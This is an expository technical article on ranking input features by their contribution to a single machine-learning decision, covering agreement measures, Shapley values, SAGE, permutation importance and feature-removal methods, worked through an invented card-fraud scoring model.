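# Ranking input features by their contribution to a single model decision

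## What it means to rank the features behind one decision

Feature attribution explains a single output of a trained machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for its contribution to that output. Sorting the parts by that number produces a ranking. For instance, when a bank's fraud system stops a payment, the explanation might list the amount first, the country second and the hour last. Lenders, hospitals and public services use such explanations to justify outcomes and guide human review, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues observe in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026). People typically read these explanations as ranked lists.

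Here, a model is a function f that takes an input with d features and returns one real number. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, puts no further condition on f, which may be a neural network, an ensemble of decision trees or anything else. If a classifier chooses among several classes, the number is its score for one of them. The instance is the single input being explained, and its features are the units that can receive a score, such as columns in a table, patches of pixels in an image or words in a text. The output is the number f returns, which is different from the decision someone bases on it. For example, a model may output a default risk of 0.83, and a lender may then apply a rule that refuses every loan with a risk above 0.5. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic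 Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers also attribute outputs to training examples and to components inside a network. Feature attribution takes the trained model as fixed and scores only the features of the input.

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define the ranking formally under the heading "Instancewise Explanation by Ranking". For an input x and a set Ψ of features, the task is to find a mapping

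r_x : Ψ → ℝ

that gives each feature ψ a real number r_x(ψ). The mapping then orders the features by their contributions to the decision on x. The subscript matters, since a different input has a different mapping and may well have a different order. Huang and colleagues call the number itself a "rank"; "attribution score" is clearer, because it leaves "rank" free for a position in the list. They also describe the result as a total order, meaning one that places every pair of features, which strictly holds only if no two scores are equal.

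The definition does not specify what "contribution" means. Under the same heading, the survey lists nine methods that compute quite different quantities, and one of them, L2X, selects the k most informative features without ordering them. Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024) complain in *RankingSHAP* that most work requires only that the most important feature get the highest value, without defining what makes one feature more important than another.

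### Scores, orders and sets

An explanation can give a vector of scores, a ranking, or a top-k set, which contains the k highest-ranked features without their order. Suppose a hypothetical explanation of a loan applicant's credit score gives −6 to existing debts, +5 to income, +2 to years in the current job and +1 to age. The vector shows that debts and income are close in size and that both far outweigh age. Sorting by absolute value gives debts, income, years in the current job, and age, but loses the distances between the scores, since scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1 would produce the same ranking. The top-2 set contains debts and income, but omits their order and the lower-ranked features.

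That last loss can hide what an auditor is looking for. Heuss and colleagues describe two models that rank job candidates. One uses the candidate's university to adjust for different grading schemes, while the other has learned to favour some universities and penalise others. For both models, a method that only selects features would probably return the university and whether the candidate meets the job requirements. An auditor would need the scores to see that the biased model puts more weight on the university than on the requirements.

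Converting scores to ranks also makes small differences look large. If two features score 5.01 and 4.99, a shift of 0.03 in either can swap them, and if the top-k cutoff falls between them, the swap changes the top-k set too. Hwang and colleagues point out that two score vectors can be close in Euclidean distance, a common measure of their difference, and still have different sets of top features.

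The order of a ranking can depend on whether features are sorted by signed score or by absolute value. In *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021), the sign of a score gives the direction in which the feature pushed the output, and the absolute value is the feature's local importance. In the loan example, debts rank first by absolute value but last by signed value, after income, job and age. Both lists are legitimate, since the signed list shows what raised the credit score most and the absolute list shows what moved it most in either direction. Top-k sets usually use absolute value, according to a footnote in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), a study of conflicts between explanation methods. If a ranked list has no signs or stated convention, a reader cannot tell whether its first entry helped or hurt the applicant.

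A ranking also need not order every pair of features. Laberge and colleagues use partial orders, which leave two features incomparable when equally good models differ on which one contributed more.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Comparing scores across methods is awkward because the scores are in different units. One method returns the coefficients of a fitted linear model, while another returns shares of a predicted probability. Most comparisons therefore use orders or sets of features. A second invented explanation of the same loan application serves as an example.

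| Feature | First explanation | Rank | Second explanation | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | −6 | 1 | −0.30 | 2 |
| Income | +5 | 2 | +0.35 | 1 |
| Years in job | +2 | 3 | +0.05 | 4 |
| Age | +1 | 4 | +0.10 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, uses the difference dᵢ between the two ranks of each feature. For n features without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

Every feature here moves by one place, so Σdᵢ² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Kendall's τ counts pairs. If C pairs stand in the same order in both lists and D pairs in opposite orders,

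τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Of the six pairs, four agree and two (debts with income, job with age) are reversed, which gives τ = 2/6, or about 0.33. Both measures run from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical orders. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies both to features sorted by absolute score and describes Kendall's τ as preferable for individual explanations because it is more sensitive to local swaps.

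Top-k overlap is the number of features shared by the two top-k sets, divided by k. In the example, it is 1 for k = 2, because debts and income are the top two features in both lists, and 0 for k = 1, because their order is reversed. Some authors divide by the size of the union of the two sets, which gives the Jaccard index. *The Disagreement Problem* includes a stricter measure, rank agreement, which counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. For k = 2, the example's rank agreement is 0. Hwang and colleagues add rank-biased overlap, a weighted average of the overlaps at every depth of the list that gives the most weight to the first places. With their weights, the example scores 0.70.

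So the same pair of lists can score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the measure. *MCIR* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for dependent features, warns that the set of top features can stay the same while the features below it change order. The top features can also change order with little effect on a measure of the whole list. In a list of twenty features, swapping only the first two reverses one pair out of 190 and leaves τ at about 0.99, even though the most important feature is now a different one. An agreement score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the measure and, for top-k measures, the value of k.

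A ranking also needs a rule for ties. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) gives tied features their average rank. When it compares only the top k of N features, it gives each of the others the rank (N + k + 1)/2, the average of ranks k + 1 through N. With ten features and k = 3, the other seven each get rank 7.

### Where "contribution" has one meaning

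For one kind of model the open word in Huang and colleagues' definition is easy to fill in. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, start from the linear model f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. They ask what each feature contributes at x₁ = 1/2, x₂ = 1/3. Their answer is the coefficient times the distance of the feature from its average:

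φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]).

Both averages are 0, so the contributions are +1 and −1. Sorting by sign puts x₁ first, and sorting by absolute value leaves a tie, even though x₂ has the larger coefficient.

The averages serve as the reference: the input, or distribution of inputs, against which a method measures contributions. Without one the question has no answer, because a contribution is always a difference from something. If the reference value of x₂ were 1/3, its contribution on this instance would be zero. (Which references make sense is a matter for the section on removing features.) The two contributions also sum to 0, and the output on the instance, 4, minus the average output, 4, is 0 as well. This property is completeness: the scores sum to the output on the instance minus the output on the reference. In symbols, with x′ for a single reference input,

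Σφᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

Sarpong and Commey describe completeness as the closest thing the field has to a universal target.

The same reasoning applies to any additive model, meaning a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. Each feature's contribution is the value of its term at the instance minus the value at the reference. This difference doesn't depend on the other features' values, so the order in which features are changed from their reference values to their actual values doesn't matter.

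This fails when features interact. *Function Trees* (2024) defines two features as interacting if the change in the output from changing one depends on the value of the other. Sarpong and Commey give the example f = x₁x₂ at the instance (1, 1). From the reference (0, 0), the output rises by 1, but changing either feature alone leaves it at 0. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each feature one half. From the reference (1, 0), only x₂ has changed, and integrated gradients gives it the whole 1 and x₁ nothing. Changing only the reference has turned a tie into a strict order. Completeness holds in both cases because it fixes only the sum of the scores, not how that sum is divided between the features.

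Redundant features cause a different problem. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), Štrumbelj and Kononenko consider the logical expression "1 OR 1". A method that hides one value at a time gives both values a score of 0, because the result is still 1 when either is hidden. But someone who knew neither value, and thought all combinations equally likely, would expect an average result of 3/4. Learning both values raises the expected result to 1, an increase of 1/4. Learning either value alone has the same effect, so the separate increases add up to 1/2, which is 1/4 too much. The authors treat this difference as an interaction of −1/4 and split it equally between the values, because it would not exist without both. Each value then gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

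The equal split is a reasonable rule for sharing credit, but the OR function doesn't dictate it. It also changes the ranking. If the model had a third, independent feature with a contribution of 0.05, that feature would rank at the top under the first account and at the bottom under the second.

### The running example: a fraud alert

A small invented model contains these difficulties together. A bank scores card payments on four features, each a number from 0 to 1, with 1 the most suspicious value:

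f = 6·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 4·min(1, 2·x₃) + x₄

| Feature | Symbol | Value on the instance | Points in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign location | x₁ | 1 | 6, jointly with new device |
| New device | x₂ | 1 | 6, jointly with foreign location |
| Amount | x₃ | 1 | 4 |
| Night-time | x₄ | 1 | 1 |

The alert fires when f exceeds 5.5. The instance is the payment (1, 1, 1, 1), whose output is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11, so the alert fires.

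Night-time's contribution is easy to calculate because its term includes no other feature. Against a reference value of 0, it adds 1 point whatever the other features are. Without that point, this payment would still score 10 and trigger the alert, so night-time contributes to the output but does not by itself change the decision.

Location and device add points only together. The first term is 0 if either feature is 0, and when one is 1, the other can add as many as 6 points. One could give each feature 3 points. One could also argue that each deserves 6, since setting either to 0 makes the whole term 0, but then the pair would receive 12 points for a term worth 6, which violates completeness.

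The amount doesn't interact with other features, but it is hard to rank because its effect saturates. Its term rises to 4 as x₃ goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat until x₃ reaches 1. The amount on this payment adds 4 points compared with an amount of 0, but reducing it slightly, or even by half, doesn't change the output. The amount ranks well above night-time in the first comparison and below it in the second. The additive rule still gives a definite answer once the reference is fixed, but that answer doesn't measure how the output responds to small changes.

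The formula for f thus does not settle the order of its own features. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Zhang and colleagues sort the methods by technique, into perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. For reading a ranking it helps more to sort them by what they take a contribution to be:

- For removal methods, it is the change in the output when the feature's value goes missing.
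- For local surrogate models, it is the feature's coefficient in a simple model fitted to imitate the original near the instance.
- For gradient methods, it is the rate at which the output responds to a small change in the feature, or the sum of such responses along a path from the reference.
- For relevance propagation, it is the share of the output that arrives at the feature when a fixed rule passes the output back through the network, layer by layer.
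- For Shapley values, it is the average change from adding the feature, taken over every order in which the features could arrive.
- For sufficient sets, it is membership in a small group of features whose values fix the decision whatever the others are.

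## Explaining one decision and explaining the whole model

All six of these meanings of contribution are local, in that each applies to a single input x. A global score gives each feature one number for a whole population of inputs, usually an average over the distribution of X, or of X together with the true outcome Y. The local and global rankings can be opposites even when both are correct. An applicant refused a loan needs the local ranking, while a bank deciding which data to keep buying needs the global one.

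*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) drew this distinction early. Most explanations at the time covered the training data as a whole, which the paper called an "ensemble view". It proposed explaining each data point separately, using the gradient of the predicted class probability. In its example, the points of one class fill a right-angled triangle in the plane. A feature-selection method applied to all the data correctly ranks the two coordinates as equally important. Both coordinates matter near the hypotenuse and the corners, but along each of the other two sides the classification depends almost entirely on one of them, so the equal ranking is misleading for points there.

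The sign of a feature's effect can also differ between instances. The same paper explains a classifier that separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two other species. *Iris setosa* has a smaller petal area than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has a larger one, so petal size matters for both species but in opposite directions.

### The fraud model over a population

Suppose that a foreign location (x₁) and a new device (x₂) always occur together in the bank's data. Both are 1 in 1% of payments and 0 in the rest. The amount (x₃) and night-time (x₄) are each 1 in half of all payments and 0 otherwise, independently of each other and of x₁ and x₂.

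For the flagged payment (1, 1, 1, 1), setting location to 0 lowers the output by 6 and setting the amount to 0 lowers it by 4. Location is 1 in only 1% of all payments, so setting it to 0 lowers the output by an average of 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 over the whole population. The average for the amount is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the amount ranks above location globally. Night-time also ranks above location globally, with an average of 0.5, although it ranks last on the flagged payment, where setting it to 0 lowers the output by 1.

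An analyst who dropped location because of its low average would stop the system from raising any alerts. An alert requires a score above 5.5, and no payment can score more than 5 without the joint term for location and device, the two features at the bottom of the global ranking.

### Three global measures

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, measures how much the model's error rises when one feature becomes uninformative. One first computes the average error on data with known outcomes. Then one shuffles a single column among the rows, leaving the others in place, and computes the error again. The score is the difference:

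PIᵢ = E[ℓ(f(X′ᵢ, X₋ᵢ), Y)] − E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where ℓ is a loss such as squared error, X′ᵢ is the shuffled value and X₋ᵢ stands for the other features. The model needs no retraining.

To compute the mean absolute local score, E|φᵢ(X)|, one runs a local method on every instance and averages the absolute values of each feature's scores. This doesn't require outcomes. It used to be slow for Shapley values, but Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found an exact algorithm for tree models that is fast enough to explain every instance in a data set.

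SAGE, from Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, applies Shapley values to the model's error. Let f_S be the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. The predictive power of S is the amount by which knowing those features reduces the error of a constant, average prediction:

v(S) = E[ℓ(E[f(X)], Y)] − E[ℓ(f_S(X_S), Y)].

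A feature's SAGE value is the average amount it adds to v over all feature orders, and the values sum to the model's total predictive power. To estimate them, the algorithm draws a random row and a random feature order, and starts from the average prediction. It reveals the features one by one, filling in the rest with values from other rows, and credits each feature with the drop in loss when it is revealed. Averaging each feature's drops over many draws gives its score, with a confidence interval.

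SAGE values also equal the average of local Shapley values computed on the loss. Covert and colleagues found that computing SAGE values through those local explanations took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations as computing them directly.

The table applies these measures to the fraud model. The permutation and SAGE columns use squared error and assume that the model is always right, so that Y = f(X).

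| Feature | Loss on flagged payment | Average loss over population | Permutation importance | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign location | 6 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| New device | 6 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Amount | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Night-time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Shuffling changes the amount in half of all payments, and each change produces a squared error of 16, so the average is 8. SAGE gives 4, the variance of the amount's term, because it replaces the missing value with an average instead of a random draw. Shuffling location changes the output only when the device is new (1% of payments) and the shuffled location is 0 (99% of draws), which gives 0.01 × 0.99 × 36 ≈ 0.36. SAGE splits the same 0.36 between location and device. All three global columns rank the amount first and location and device last.

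SAGE takes more work than permutation importance, which shuffles feature values, and how much it gains depends on the use. Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of random feature subsets from five data sets and correlated each model's performance with the summed importance of its features. The correlations for SAGE and permutation importance differed by at most 0.003 on every data set. However, SAGE was better at picking out the most useful pixels of handwritten digits.

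### Effect on the output and effect on the error

A feature can change predictions without improving them. Suppose night-time payments are no more likely to be fraudulent than others, so that the correct score would have a constant 0.5 in place of x₄. The model is then off by 0.5 on every payment, a squared error of 0.25. Night-time moves the output by 0.5 from its average on every payment, so its mean absolute score is 0.5. Its permutation importance is 0, because the errors are just as large after shuffling. Its SAGE value is −0.25, because averaging the feature out would remove the error.

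So the same feature has a positive, a zero and a negative score, and all three are correct. According to Covert and colleagues, Shapley values for the variance of the output equal SAGE values only when the loss is squared error and the model predicts the true conditional mean. They also used SAGE values to find faulty data. When they shifted the month by one in a bank-marketing test set, the month's SAGE value fell far below its value on clean data, although the model was the same.

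Local rankings usually order features by their contribution to the model's output. One can also rank them by their contribution to the loss, but this requires the true outcome, which a lender doesn't have when it refuses a loan. The top-ranked feature for a decision may therefore be the one that made the decision wrong.

### What averaging local scores loses

Signed scores can cancel when averaged across decisions. For a linear model, the contribution βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) averages to exactly 0 for every feature, however large its coefficient. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this but discards the direction, which was the only difference between the two explanations in the iris example.

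Averaging absolute values also mixes how often a feature matters with how much it matters. An average loss of 0.06 points could come from 6 points on 1% of payments or from 0.06 points on all of them. More generally, Lundberg and colleagues note that a feature with low global importance may be extremely important for particular people. In a mortality data set of 14,407 people, they used the individual scores to find rare risk factors with large effects, which an average would have ranked lower.

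For some purposes, though, a ranking should reflect how often each feature occurs. Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data*, studied a linear model that predicted interest in a luxury retailer from several million features, each recording whether a person had visited a certain web address. Ranking by coefficient favoured sites that hardly anyone visited, so they instead summed local scores over all users. They tried two local methods. The first looked for the smallest set of visits whose removal would change the prediction, and the second used approximate Shapley values. The first method ranked ebay.com first, while its coefficient ranked only 17th. For a given number of listed sites, the summed rankings accounted for about twice as many positive classifications as the coefficients did. The summed rankings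 therefore summarise the model better, but the high rank of ebay.com does not help explain the model's decision about a user who never visited it.

### Choosing which feature to obtain next

Sometimes each feature has a cost, as when a doctor orders tests. Static selection acquires the same features for every instance, so a global ranking is enough. Active feature acquisition chooses the next feature for each instance based on the values already seen. Comparing the two shows whether ranking features separately for each instance is more useful in practice than a single global ranking.

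*Active Feature Acquisition Via Explainability-driven Ranking* (Guney, Saichandran and colleagues, ICML 2025) uses local explanations to learn the order in which to acquire features. The method trains a classifier and ranks the features of every training instance, mostly by Shapley values. A second network then learns to predict the next feature in that ranking from the features obtained so far. In a final stage, this network trains on its own imperfect choices. On a breast-cancer gene dataset, this stage raised average accuracy over the first 20 acquired features from 62.5% to 69.8%.

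The reported results on nine data sets are better than or comparable to those of all the rival methods, including a static one, the concrete autoencoder. An "empirical oracle" that followed each test instance's own ranking did better still. It isn't a usable policy, because computing that ranking requires the whole instance and the choice of features may reveal the class.

The evidence against static selection is weaker than it looks. The concrete autoencoder chooses features without using the labels, so it isn't a ranking by predictive power. The new method is also partly static, because it first obtains the same three features for every instance, chosen by their average rank. On ImageNette, a set of photographs cut into 196 patches, it reached 63.6% accuracy with two patches and 75.0% with five. Instance-wise choice played no part in the two-patch result, since those patches were the same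 for every image. On the same data, only 11% of the first ten patches it chose were in the instance's own top ten, compared with about 5% for random choice. The overlap was 77% on a spam data set with 57 features.

*AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an independent benchmark, compared static selection with several acquisition methods, though not with Guney's, and found mixed results. With a fixed budget, static selection was among the best methods on diabetes diagnosis, bank marketing and deaths in intensive care. Instance-wise selection was substantially better on an AIDS trial, on images of clothing and on CUBE, an artificial data set in which the position of the informative features depends on the class. A single global order therefore loses little on some data, and the gain from instance-wise selection depends on how much the useful features vary between instances.

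The order in which a policy acquires features is also not quite a ranking of their contributions. Schütz and colleagues built a variant of CUBE in which one feature carries no information about the class by itself but determines which block of ten other features is informative. With three blocks and no noise, a policy that always takes the most informative next feature needs 5.7 features on average. The best policy needs 3.25 because it starts with the feature that identifies the informative block.

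### The dispute over global Shapley scores

Global Shapley methods can give a positive score to a feature that plays no part in producing the outcome. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, simulated two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome that depended only on the first. SAGE, one such method, gave the second feature a positive score.

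If the outcome equals the first feature, the second feature alone explains 0.6² = 0.36 of the variance, because it helps to predict the first, but it explains nothing when added after the first. Averaging over the two orders gives the second feature 0.18 and the first 0.82. An independent feature with a real effect a tenth as large as the first feature's, in variance, would rank below the irrelevant second feature. For a scientist using the ranking to decide which genes to study, the second feature would be a false discovery.

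In 2024, Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman criticised Shapley importance, arguing that it requires estimates for many feature subsets, some of them poor, and that the resulting mixture has no tangible meaning. They proposed that importance should not depend on correlations between a feature and the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that this depends on the purpose. For example, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap as predictors of house prices. Discounting both makes sense for someone interested in unique contributions, but not for someone interested in useful predictors.

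They therefore require only that a feature score zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome once all the others are known. The original version of SAGE, which fills in missing features conditionally on the known ones, fails this test. Permutation importance passes when applied to the ideal model, because that model ignores a feature that adds nothing, so shuffling it has no effect. The version of SAGE that fills in missing features without regard to the known ones also passes.

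The defence of the original definition is that a feature the model doesn't use may still deserve some credit. Covert and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the definition can credit such features, and thought this was sometimes desirable. They note that under the version that ignores correlations, race can score zero even if the model relies on zip code, which is correlated with race. An auditor looking for discrimination would want to see that connection. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples showing that the Shapley axioms don't by themselves make a score suitable for selecting features. They conclude that the quantity divided among the features must match the purpose of the selection.

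The minimal requirement also has a problem with duplicated features. In the fraud population, location and device always have the same value, so each adds nothing once the other is known, and both would score zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and suggest keeping one feature from each group of duplicates. That works for studying the population, but the bank's formula can still raise an alert only when both features are 1.

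## Removing features, and what replaces them

The most direct way to measure a feature's contribution is to remove it and see how much the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes this as an application of John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two cases that differ in one circumstance. But most models can't run with a feature missing. The fraud model needs four numbers, so a method that removes one has to put something in its place, and the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking.

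### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert and colleagues identify 26 methods that work by removing features, including permutation importance and SAGE, and show that three choices define each method. The first is how to remove features, which gives a function F(x_S), the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The second is which behaviour to measure, such as the output or the model's error, which assigns a number u(S) to every set of features. The third is how to summarise these numbers, of which there are 2^d for d features, as one score per feature or as a single set of important features.

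The paper lists 14 ways to remove features, six behaviours and eight summaries. Any combination is possible, which makes 672 in total, and the paper tests more than 60 new ones.

F(x_S) should not depend on the values of the absent features, but two techniques break this rule. Blurring part of an image leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains recognisable, so the model still receives information about them. LIME, a surrogate method covered in the next section, replaces a category in a table with one drawn from the other categories, so the replacement still depends on the original.

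The ranking also depends on which behaviour the analyst measures. The amount ranks above night-time on the flagged payment if the analyst measures the score. The two tie at zero if the analyst measures whether the alert fires, because it still fires when either one is removed.

### Removing one feature, or adding one

Occlusion sets one feature (or one patch of an image) to zero and records the loss:

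aᵢ = u(D) − u(D∖{i}),

where D is the set of all features. One can also start from an empty input and record the gain from adding a single feature, u({i}) − u(∅). The table shows both for the flagged payment (1, 1, 1, 1), with absent features set to 0. The last column belongs to RISE, a random-masking method explained below.

| Feature | Loss when removed alone | Gain when added alone | RISE score |
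|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign location | 6 | 0 | 5.5 |
| New device | 6 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Amount | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Night-time | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |

The losses sum to 17, although the output is 11 and an all-zeros input scores 0. The extra 6 comes from counting the joint term twice, since removing location and device together lowers the output by 6, while their separate losses sum to 12. The gains sum to 5, which is 6 too few, because neither location nor device adds anything without the other. The two features therefore rank first by removal and last by addition.

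When features are redundant, like the two values in "1 OR 1", removing one changes nothing, while adding one to an empty input produces the full effect. So removal overrates features that only have an effect together and underrates features that can substitute for each other, and addition does the reverse.

These two summaries are popular partly because each needs only one altered input per feature. Most of the others require, in principle, all 2^d sets of features, so methods that use them rely on sampling or another shortcut.

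### Random masks

RISE was designed for images. It draws many random masks, each of which keeps every feature with probability 0.5 and sets the rest to zero. A feature's score is the average output over the masks that kept it:

aᵢ = E[u(S) | i ∈ S].

Half of the masks that keep location also keep device, so the joint term adds 3 on average. The amount adds 2 on average and night-time 0.5, for a total of 5.5. Only a quarter of the masks that keep the amount also keep both location and device, so for these masks the joint term adds 1.5 on average, the amount adds 4 and night-time adds 0.5, for a total of 6. The amount now ranks first, location and device tie for second, and night-time is last, which differs from both earlier orders.

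A feature that the model ignored would score 4, the average over all masks, rather than 0, so night-time's score of 4.5 is only 0.5 above no effect.

The order also depends on how many features the masks keep. When each feature is kept with a probability of 0.8, location and device score 8.8 and the amount scores 8.64, which restores the removal order. With a probability of 0.1, the amount scores 4.16, night-time 1.46, and location and device 1.1, which is the addition order. The order changes because the probability determines whether features are mostly tested in nearly full inputs or nearly empty ones.

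### Learned masks

Other methods search for one good mask instead of averaging over many. Meaningful Perturbations looks for a small set of features whose removal lowers the output a lot, by minimising

u(D∖S) + λ|S|,

where λ is a price for each feature removed. Extremal Perturbations looks for the k features that keep the output highest when everything else is absent. Checking every set would take too long, so both methods let a mask take any value between 0 and 1 and solve the resulting continuous problem.

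On the flagged payment, Meaningful Perturbations would remove location or device but never both, because once one is gone, removing the other adds a penalty of λ without lowering the score further. The result would highlight an arbitrary one of two equally important features.

Extremal Perturbations has a different problem as a source of rankings, because the best k features it selects for each k may not fit any single order. For example, the best single feature to keep is the amount, which scores 4. The best pair is location and device, which scores 6, while the amount and night-time score 5. The best three are location, device and the amount. No ranking can start with the amount and also have location and device as its first two entries.

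### Orders built region by region

A greedy search always produces a ranking because it never undoes a choice. It starts from an empty input and repeatedly adds the feature with the largest gain. On the flagged payment, it adds the amount first, then night-time, then location and device. The amount and night-time together score 5, too little to fire the alert, although location and device alone would have fired it. A backward search starts from the full input and repeatedly removes the feature with the smallest loss. It removes night-time first and the amount second, so location and device rank highest.

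LiMA (Less input is More faithful for Attribution), a recent method for images and audio, divides an input into regions and ranks them from both ends of the list (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *Less is More*). At each step, it adds the most valuable region to the set of regions already chosen. During the same search, it collects regions with small gains and uses them to build the bottom of the list. The value of a set combines four scores, including the model's confidence and a measure of how well the regions work together.

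The best-known guarantees for greedy search apply to submodular functions, where the gain from adding an item never grows as the set gets larger. The fraud model breaks this condition because adding device gains 0 points on its own but 6 once location is present. The LiMA paper does not assume submodularity, because image regions can also complement or interfere with each other. It finds that these interactions are more complex in larger models and in wrong predictions, which makes accurate attribution harder.

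Insertion and deletion tests add or remove regions of the input in ranked order and track the model's output. Across eight models and six data sets, LiMA improved on earlier methods by an average of 36.3% on insertion tests and 39.6% on deletion tests, and it ran 1.6 times as fast as a plain greedy search. Some of the improvement in test scores is to be expected, because LiMA chooses regions largely by their effect on the output and so comes close to optimising for the tests themselves.

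### Fixed, marginal and conditional replacement

So far, removing a feature has meant setting it to 0. This is reasonable for the fraud model, since 0 is the least suspicious value. In an image, however, 0 is usually black, so setting a black object's pixels to 0 may change nothing even if the model relies on that object.

There are three main alternatives for F(x_S). Write S̄ for the absent features.

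- Fixed replacement gives them the values of one reference input: f(x_S, x′_S̄).
- Marginal replacement draws them from the data without regard to the features still present, and averages the outputs: E[f(x_S, X_S̄)].
- Conditional replacement draws them only from cases that match the features still present: E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Sarpong and Commey note that marginal and conditional replacement agree only when the features are independent. The table shows the results of marginal, conditional and fixed-value replacement for the flagged payment, removing one feature at a time and trying two fixed values. It uses the previous section's population, in which location and device are always equal (both are 1 in 1% of payments).

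| Feature | Set to 0 | Set to its mean | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign location | 6 | 5.94 | 5.94 | 0 |
| New device | 6 | 5.94 | 5.94 | 0 |
| Amount | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Night-time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mean amount is 0.5, which no payment in this population has. The amount's term is already at its maximum there, so substituting the mean doesn't change the output and ranks the amount last. Marginal replacement averages the outputs for amounts of 0 and 1, which gives a loss of 2. When a model is nonlinear, its output for the average input can differ from the average of its outputs.

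The conditional column corresponds to prediction difference analysis, or PredDiff. Like occlusion, PredDiff removes one feature at a time, but it averages the prediction over the values that feature could plausibly have had, given the others. For images, it approximates this by conditioning only on bordering pixels. In the fraud example, a new device implies a foreign location and vice versa, so removing either one loses no information. Both features therefore score 0 and tie for last place, even though they caused the alert.

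### A copied feature

An even smaller model isolates the difference. Suppose f(a, b) = a and b is an exact copy of a in the data. Both features equal 1 on the instance and have a mean of 0.

Suppose only b is present. Under conditional replacement, b = 1 implies a = 1, so the expected output is 1. Under marginal replacement, a varies as it usually does regardless of b, so the expected output is 0. When a is present, the output is 1 under either method.

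Marginal replacement therefore always gives a score of 1 to a and 0 to b, whether one removes features or adds them. Conditional replacement always gives a and b the same score, which is 0 if one removes each feature from the full input, 1 if one adds each to an empty input, and ½ if one averages the two results, as Shapley values do. The model ignores b, yet in two of these three versions b gets the same positive score as a, the only feature the model uses.

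### The dispute over dependent features

Researchers disagree about how to handle this kind of example in SHAP, a widely used method and software package that computes Shapley values for predictions. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's 2017 SHAP paper defined a feature's absence using conditional averages but approximated these with marginal ones, because conditional averages are hard to compute. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) set out to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the marginal averages were correct and that the conditional definition was wrong.

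Both groups want completeness relative to the average output, and both accept βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) as the answer for a linear model with independent features. They first disagree about what F(x_S) means. Aas and colleagues want it to resemble the model's output when one knows only the features in S. The conditional average is the natural choice because it predicts that output with the smallest expected squared error. Janzing and colleagues define F(x_S) as the output one would expect after setting the inputs in S to their values and leaving the other inputs alone. This is an intervention in Judea Pearl's theory of causality, and it leads to the marginal average.

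They also interpret the dependence between features differently. Aas and colleagues point out that real features are rarely independent, so they think marginal replacement relies on a false assumption. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Foreign locations and new devices may occur together in the world, but a programmer can change one input without changing the other. On this view, marginal replacement deliberately breaks the dependence to find out what each input does, so it doesn't assume independence.

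Another difference is whether an unused feature must score zero. Shapley values guarantee a zero score for a feature that never changes F. In the copied-feature model, b changes the conditional F from 0 to 1, so it can receive credit without violating this guarantee. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge this but think the guarantee should apply to the model f, which b never affects. In their version of the example, the features are 0 or 1 with a mean of ½, and the copy scores ¼ when both features equal 1.

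Experiments can't settle whether marginal or conditional replacement is better, because each side measures error against its own definition of the correct values. Aas and colleagues computed the true conditional Shapley values for simulated data and found that marginal replacement estimated them inaccurately. In a ten-feature simulation with skewed data, their best method reduced the average error from 1.18 to 0.20. Janzing and colleagues used linear models, took βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) as the truth even for dependent features, and found that conditional replacement estimated it inaccurately. Marginal replacement produces exactly that formula for a linear model, so their choice of truth favored it from the start.

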